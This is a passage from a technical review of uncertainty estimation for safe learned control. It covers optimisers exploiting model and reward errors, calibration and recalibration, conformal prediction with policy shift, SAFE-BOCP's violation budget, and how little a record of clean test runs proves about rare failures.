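|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of a long search | 17.4 | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 1.9 | 0.41 | 30.1 |
| Proposals from a network trained on recordings | 1.2 | 0.28 | 23.0 |

The same model's predictions were about nine times as overoptimistic for actions found by searching as for recorded actions from the same states. The predictions also no longer distinguished better searched actions from worse ones. The recorded actions led to poor choices too, but because nobody had selected them for the current target.

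Longer searches mostly improved the predicted result rather than the actual one. In a related test, the first ten steps of optimisation reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the actual error was 23.4, while overoptimism had risen from 8.6 to 16.7.

The errors can also come from a learned reward. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gave a planner the true simulator, so that only its learned scoring of plans could be wrong. For one task, a person compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, and the choices matched the true ranking in about 98% of the pairs the person could decide. A gentle search with the resulting score opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but a hard search never opened it. The imitation policy that both searches started from had succeeded in all ten of its runs.

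They also prove that if the scoring errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ across $N$ candidates, the top-scoring candidate's advantage over the average candidate can be overstated by at most $\sigma\sqrt{N-1}$. An error common to all candidates does not count, because it leaves their order unchanged. The limit is 16$\sigma$ for 256 candidates and 316$\sigma$ for 100,000. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the overstatement for 100,000 candidates would be only about 4.4$\sigma$. Accuracy on test data does not measure $\sigma$, because the planner's candidates differ from the test data.

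### What no posterior covers

A posterior describes uncertainty only within a chosen model. If the model is wrong, more data can narrow the posterior around a wrong answer. Suppose the car's distance sensor always reads 5 cm too far, with random noise of 10 cm on top, but the model accounts only for the noise. After 100 readings from a parked car, the posterior standard deviation is 1 cm, and the true distance is five standard deviations from the estimate. After 10,000 readings, the true distance is 50 standard deviations away. The exact Bayesian calculation gives this result, so replacing an ensemble with a Gaussian process would not help. A wrong length scale can cause the same problem in a Gaussian process, and a recalibrated temperature sensor could have made all ten of BCOOLER's networks confidently wrong.

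Software can introduce similar errors. Singh found that the released evaluation code for the ANYmal D model paired each state with the previous step's action, which raised the one-step error by 55%. If a robot's control software had this bug, every network in the ensemble would receive the same wrong input.

Causes missing from the records are harder to find. The sepsis policy's data, for example, did not include decisions to stop intensive treatment.

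A controller can cause harm even when its model predicts correctly, if the designers left a hazard out of the constraints. The model may correctly predict that the car will hit a parked bicycle, but if neither the reward nor the cost penalizes hitting bicycles, nothing makes the controller avoid it.

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) shows what can happen when an uncertainty penalty must replace such a constraint. A simulated robot crossed a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. Its planner chose the path that ended closest to the goal, with an optional penalty for risk.

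| Penalty (at the highest weight tested) | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Uncertainty of the learned model | 34% |
| Collision risk learned from past crashes | 14% |
| Short predicted time to a collision | 11% |
| Small distance to the nearest obstacle | 1% |

All four types of model in the study passed a standard calibration test. But once the robot had seen a moving obstacle, the models could predict what would happen near it, so uncertainty there was low. Uncertainty was higher in open areas, so the penalty on uncertainty pushed the robot towards predictable places, some of which were dangerous. Across all visited states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11.

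The rise from 52 to 68 collisions in 200 runs could partly be chance, but there was no sign of the protection the penalty was meant to give. The test was also a hard one for uncertainty penalties, because the planner's objective had no other term for collisions. Wang's experiment shows that penalizing uncertainty cannot replace measuring the hazard itself, but it does not show that adding an uncertainty penalty to a predicted collision cost, as SOOPER does, is harmful. Wang limits the conclusion to robots that cannot observe everything relevant and whose costs jump suddenly, as in a collision.

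### Do the proposed remedies work?

Making an ensemble more varied helps more than making it larger, as Singh's separate networks showed, though variety did not close the gap. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 networks, which measures disagreement more precisely, but all 100 learn from the same records and can share an error. Switching to an approximate Bayesian neural network is unlikely to help. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles have consistently done better than such methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. In Bakshi and Bose's planning experiments, ensembles reduced the damage in some settings and made it worse in others.

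A Gaussian process with a standard kernel automatically keeps its uncertainty high far from the data. For neural networks, engineers can add a separate measure of how unusual a state is. *Neural Motion Simulator* (2025) fitted a density model to the training data and penalised policies for entering low-density states. This stopped the reward from falling late in training on a simulated running task, but the result covers only that task and concerns performance rather than safety.

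A score that averages disagreement and distance from the training data may not carry over to other models. Vakalis found that it raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024 on the models it was designed for, but lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 on two other kinds of model. It also seems a poor remedy for the problem in Dreamer, where the simulated trajectory moves toward states similar to the training data, so the penalty would fall just as the prediction went wrong.

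Shorter predictions give small errors less time to build up, and new measurements can correct them. When Dreamer's model received real images from an unfamiliar start, its position error shrank instead of growing. But Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that short horizons can make a controller short-sighted. BCOOLER's 15-minute predictions, for example, were too short for deciding when to switch off a chiller. Short predictions can also be poorly calibrated. The ANYmal D model's disagreement was already far too small after one step.

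Searching fewer candidates makes it less likely that an unsafe one passes. In the filter example, cutting the search to 100 unsafe candidates would reduce the chance that any of them passes to about 10%. Liu and colleagues had the model choose among 100 proposals from a network trained on recordings, without optimising them further. The actual error was 20.2, lower than at any tested length of the original search. The share of intermediate targets inside the maze's walls fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A controller limited in this way stays close to recorded behaviour, so it may miss better actions that nobody has tried.

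Of the remedies that Bakshi and Bose tried, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, because it corrects the score where the search exploits its errors. They could do this in a simulator, but on a real machine someone would have to run those trajectories first or find another way to judge how they would end.

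## How can uncertainty estimates be tested and corrected for safety?

Engineers can check a model for overconfidence by comparing its stated probabilities with what actually happens. If the two agree, the model is calibrated. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, give a formal definition for predicted quantities, such as the car's clearance from the nearest tyre. For each input $X$, the model outputs a probability distribution for the outcome $Y$. Write $F_X^{-1}(p)$ for the value that, according to the model, the outcome will not exceed with probability $p$. The model is calibrated if

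$$\Pr\big(Y\le F_X^{-1}(p)\big)=p\quad\text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The true clearance should therefore fall below the model's 5% point in 5% of cases, and below its median in half of them.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident near the limit

The probability in this definition is an average over all inputs, so excess caution on some inputs can hide overconfidence on others. Suppose a controller treats the 5% point as the smallest clearance it has to plan for, and engineers check 1,000 predictions.

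| Part of the track | Predictions | Cases with a true clearance below the 5% point | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open track | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Close to the tyres | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Whole track | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but close to the tyres the bound fails six times as often as it should. Safety depends on calibration near the limit, which is harder to check because each kind of situation needs its own data. With only ten predictions close to the tyres, there would be a 15% chance of seeing at most one failure, which would not look suspicious.

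Calibration for safety also has to be one-sided. A 95% interval should leave 2.5% of outcomes on each side. If 5% fall outside it, all with the car closer to the tyre than predicted, the interval passes the usual test even though the dangerous error is twice as common as expected.

The probabilities have to be accurate for the actions that the policy chooses. A test on random actions misses the selection effect, in which an optimiser favours actions that the model's errors make look better than they are.

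### Correcting the probabilities after training

Kuleshov and colleagues showed how to correct a trained model without changing it, a step called recalibration:

1. For each recorded outcome, find the probability that the model gave to that value or anything lower.
2. For each probability level $p$, count how often this number was at most $p$.
3. Fit a rising curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies.
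4. Apply the curve to every new prediction.

If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% point, for example, the corrected model treats that value as its 80% point.

The method works with any model that outputs a distribution, including Gaussian processes and ensembles. In a test on grocery sales, the original 90% intervals from a Bayesian neural network missed most of the sales figures, while the corrected ones contained about 90% of them. A simulated shop that used the corrected model to order stock earned $61,690, only slightly more than the $60,894 earned by one that used an ensemble.

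Recalibration applies the same curve to every input, so it cannot repair the model in the table. That model's 5% point is already right on average, so the curve would leave it unchanged. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021) calls this form of calibration "limited" and proposes a stronger one, in which the frequencies must also be right among all cases that receive the same predicted distribution.

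*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) added recalibration to the learning loop. After every round of experience, the program sets some data aside, retrains the model on the rest, and fits a new recalibration curve to the held-out data. On a simulated running robot, an ensemble corrected this way needed about half as many steps as the leading method of the time.

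Better calibration does not always mean less harm. In Malik and colleagues' stock-ordering test, recalibration reduced combined waste and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units, but waste alone rose from 3,148 to 7,466. The planner weighted both errors equally, so this result was better for its objective. If waste had been the dangerous outcome, the better-calibrated system would have been less safe. Malik and colleagues note that a miscalibrated interval makes failure more likely, but they did not test safety limits.

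Safety theory often assumes much more than recalibration provides. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) says it is very common to assume a calibrated model, meaning one whose bounds contain the true dynamics at all times with high probability. The paper adds that engineers can recalibrate a neural network's one-step predictions, but matching predicted probabilities to observed frequencies on average does not guarantee that the bounds hold in every state.

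Recalibration also needs data from the conditions in which the model will be used. In the table, 10% of the predictions were for places close to the tyres. If a new policy spends 60% of its time there, the bound meant to fail in 5% of cases will fail in about 19%, even though the model and the car are unchanged. Refitting the curve after each round helps, but each new curve is fitted to data from the previous policy and may not hold for the next one.

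### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own probabilities with a margin taken from its past errors. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets out the general procedure. For the car's smallest clearance during a drive, it could work like this:

1. Collect $n$ drives that the model did not train on.
2. Give each drive a score, the predicted clearance minus the true one. A high score means that the prediction was dangerously optimistic.
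3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. Call it $q$.
4. Subtract $q$ from every new prediction.

With 99 drives and $\alpha=5\%$, $q$ is the 95th smallest score. If $q$ is 8 cm, the controller treats a predicted clearance of 40 cm as 32 cm.

The proof assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old drives and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 95 with 95% probability. This argument needs no prior, kernel or norm bound, and it holds even for a poor model, which gets a larger margin.

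The score can also include the model's uncertainty. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation, so that the margin is wider where the model is less certain. This suits models like the one for ANYmal D, whose disagreement ranked errors well but was far too small, because the procedure uses data to find how much to scale the disagreement up.

Still, the 95% is an average over drives like those in the calibration set, so it can hide failures close to the tyres, as in the table. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for a moving machine. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that data collected over time can easily violate it, and uses a version of conformal prediction that keeps re-estimating the margin during operation.

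### When the policy changes

A new policy breaks exchangeability because it produces different drives. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect using 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm and a fixed model that predicts the next camera image in compressed form. The model's errors tended to be larger for larger movements, so Mittal and Gupta drew the calibration data mainly from small movements and the test data mainly from large ones. When the difference between the two sets was greatest, prediction sets meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 55%.

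They corrected this by giving each calibration example the weight

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{new}}(s)}{d_{\text{old}}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $d$ is how often a policy visits state $s$ and $\pi$ is how often it then chooses action $a$. As in importance sampling on patient records, examples that resemble the new policy's behaviour count for more. With estimated weights, coverage rose to 90.9%. The price was a loss of effective data, since 500 weighted examples were worth only about 73 unweighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 made better use of the data but reduced coverage to 83.8%.

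The test favoured this correction. Mittal and Gupta created the shift by resampling the same 192 movements, so the calibration data contained every kind of movement in the test. If a new policy does something the old one never did, the calibration data has no example of it to weight, as with the untreated patients missing from the sepsis records.

Another remedy is to widen the margin before each policy update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance for how much the score could rise between one policy and the next, which requires a known bound on that rise. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers data shifts caused by caution itself when robots share space with others. If a car keeps a larger distance, other drivers react differently, and the margin calculated from their old behaviour may be wrong.

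In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) instead limit how far the policy may change. They start with a safe policy and allow the new one to choose any action at most $\beta$ times as often as the safe policy does. Data from the safe policy determine the largest acceptable $\beta$. Their proof accounts for using the same data to select the policy, which would invalidate ordinary conformal guarantees. They tested the method on choosing which data to collect and on designing molecules, but not on a robot.

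### Conformal filters on real robots

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, used conformal prediction on a robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. An ensemble estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of each action. The filter treats uncertainty above a threshold as a failure to avoid, and switches to a fallback policy if the proposed action would lead to such a failure.

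They set the threshold using recordings kept out of training, and treated each whole recording as one example because its steps depend on each other. Then they replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower. With their filter, the tower fell less often than with a similar filter that ignored uncertainty.

In a simulated block-pulling task with 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with the new filter, which accounted for it. In a simpler simulated driving task, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

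The conformal guarantee limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by flagging familiar behaviour as unfamiliar, but not how often it lets a dangerous action through. Seo and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for the whole system.

Limiting missed failures requires examples of failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* calibrates its filter on recordings of a robot spilling a bottle's contents. By the ranking argument, catching at least 95% of spills requires at least 19 recorded spills, and catching at least 99% requires at least 99. Collecting this many failures is practical for spills but not for serious crashes.

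*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested confidence estimates on a small physical car under four kinds of real change. According to the paper, temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts all confidence values with a single number, becomes much less effective when conditions change. The proposed method also accounts for how unusual the camera images and the car's motion are. The motion signal added little, because faults in the motion also showed up in the images.

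### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, applied the online form to the tuning of machine settings. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, searches like SafeOpt but changes the multiple $\beta$ in the safety bound after every trial. The designer chooses what share $\alpha$ of the trials may be unsafe. The algorithm then keeps a running balance,

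$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha'),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 after a safe one, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $\alpha'$ is a slightly stricter target than $\alpha$. If $\Delta$ is between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is the multiple at which a Gaussian interval would contain the truth with probability $\Delta$. At or below 0, $\beta$ is zero. At 1 or above, it is infinite, and the algorithm may use only settings that engineers knew to be safe at the start.

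Suppose the designer allows 10% of 50 trials to be unsafe, sets $\eta=2$ and starts with a balance of 0.5. The stricter target is then 7.7%.

| Moment | Balance | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| After four safe trials | −0.11 | 0 |
| After an unsafe fifth trial | 1.73 | Infinite |
| After five more safe trials | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| After another three safe trials | 0.51 | 0.7 |

No unsafe trial can happen while the multiple is infinite, which limits how high the balance can rise. So at most five of the 50 trials can be unsafe, even if the kernel and length scale are completely wrong. The proof still requires that the starting settings stay safe and that a measurement reveals each violation. For noisy measurements, another version counts a trial as safe only if the reading clears the limit by a margin, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

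This algorithm becomes less careful after a run of safe trials. With a multiple of zero, it may try a setting with a 50% chance of being unsafe according to the model.

In simulations where the kernel's length scale was set three times too long, SafeOpt aimed for no violations, but its running share of unsafe trials was above 30% for a considerable part of the search. SAFE-BOCP kept unsafe trials within its 30% allowance and reached 97.5% of the best possible performance, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid norm bound, it made no unsafe trials and performed almost as well as SAFE-BOCP with a 10% allowance. Engineers who can justify those assumptions therefore gain little by accepting violations.

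Zhang and colleagues also tested SAFE-BOCP and SafeOpt on film recommendations, where "unsafe" meant a rating below 4 out of 5, and on a simulated chemical reactor. SAFE-BOCP met its targets in both. SafeOpt recommended some films that users rated below 4, and it met its target on the reactor only when the measurements were noisy enough to make it more cautious.

Limiting the long-run rate of violations makes sense if each one does little harm and the machine can continue afterwards. But the rate counts all violations equally, whether the car brushes a tyre or breaks an axle, and five broken axles in 50 trials would be unacceptable. A smaller $\alpha$ does not solve this, because 1% of 50 trials is less than one violation, so the first would exceed the limit. Without assumptions about the function, any new setting could cause a violation. Ruling out every violation therefore requires either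 trying nothing new or assuming something about the machine, such as SafeOpt's norm bound or LoSBO's limit on the slope.

### How little a clean record proves

If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Record without a violation | $n$ | 95% upper limit |
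|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues' first quadrotor experiment | 30 flights | 9.5% per flight |
| Spinal-cord stimulation | 564 trials | 0.53% per trial |
| Zhan and colleagues' data centre | 2,000 hours | 0.15% per hour |

Even the data centre's record is compatible with about one violation a month. These upper limits are also too low, because the trials were not independent. All 564 stimulation trials involved the same patient, and the algorithm chose patterns similar to ones that had already proved safe. With only one patient ($n = 1$), the upper limit on the share of other patients who would have at least one unsafe trial during such a treatment is 95%.

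To show that the violation rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million independent trials without a violation. At eight trials a day, the pace of the spinal-cord study, this would take about 1,000 years. One violation would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

Conformal prediction has the same problem. According to *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026), a guarantee with failure probability $\delta$ needs at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ samples, which is 999,999 for one in a million. This is fewer than the three million required by the $3/n$ rule because the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, while the $3/n$ rule adds 95% confidence in the result.

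Industrial safety targets can be stricter still. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at its highest level for continuous operation. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. This target applies to a complete safety function, and the standard gives no procedure for validating a learned model's uncertainty estimates.

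### Evidence that does not require a failure

Rare failures are hard to study safely because the test itself can cause the harm. If a controller crashes once in 1,000 drives, a road test is likely to reveal this only through a crash. Engineers therefore have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

A million simulated trials require only computing time. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* draws many possible values for a robot's unknown properties, simulates each one and applies conformal prediction to the results. The resulting probability applies to robots whose properties follow the sampled distribution. If the real robot has a fault that the simulator leaves out, simulated runs give no information about that fault, however many succeed.

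Near misses provide more data than crashes. Suppose a car touches a tyre in one of every 10,000 drives but passes within 2 cm of a tyre in one of every 100. A test of 1,000 drives will probably include about ten near misses and no contact, so engineers can notice if near misses become more common. This works only for crashes that develop in the same way as near misses. A sudden brake failure, for example, may cause a crash without any earlier near misses.

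*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that compares the whole distribution of costs from recent runs with a safe reference distribution, and switches to recovery behaviour if the high-cost end departs from the reference. On control benchmarks, this made violations during training rarer and less severe.

Experts can find some faults before anything goes wrong. BCOOLER's developers did so by checking whether predicted energy use responded to each setting as engineers expected. But this can catch only mistakes the experts know to look for.

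Independent safeguards do the most to reduce the testing needed. Suppose the learned filter misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and a separate emergency stop fails once in 1,000 activations. If the failures are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past both. Engineers can support each figure with about 3,000 tests, instead of the three million needed to test the combined rate directly, and they can trigger the emergency stop deliberately under safe conditions. As with BCOOLER's overlapping safeguards, the calculation is wrong if both miss the same actions. That is less likely if the emergency stop has its own sensor and uses no learned model.
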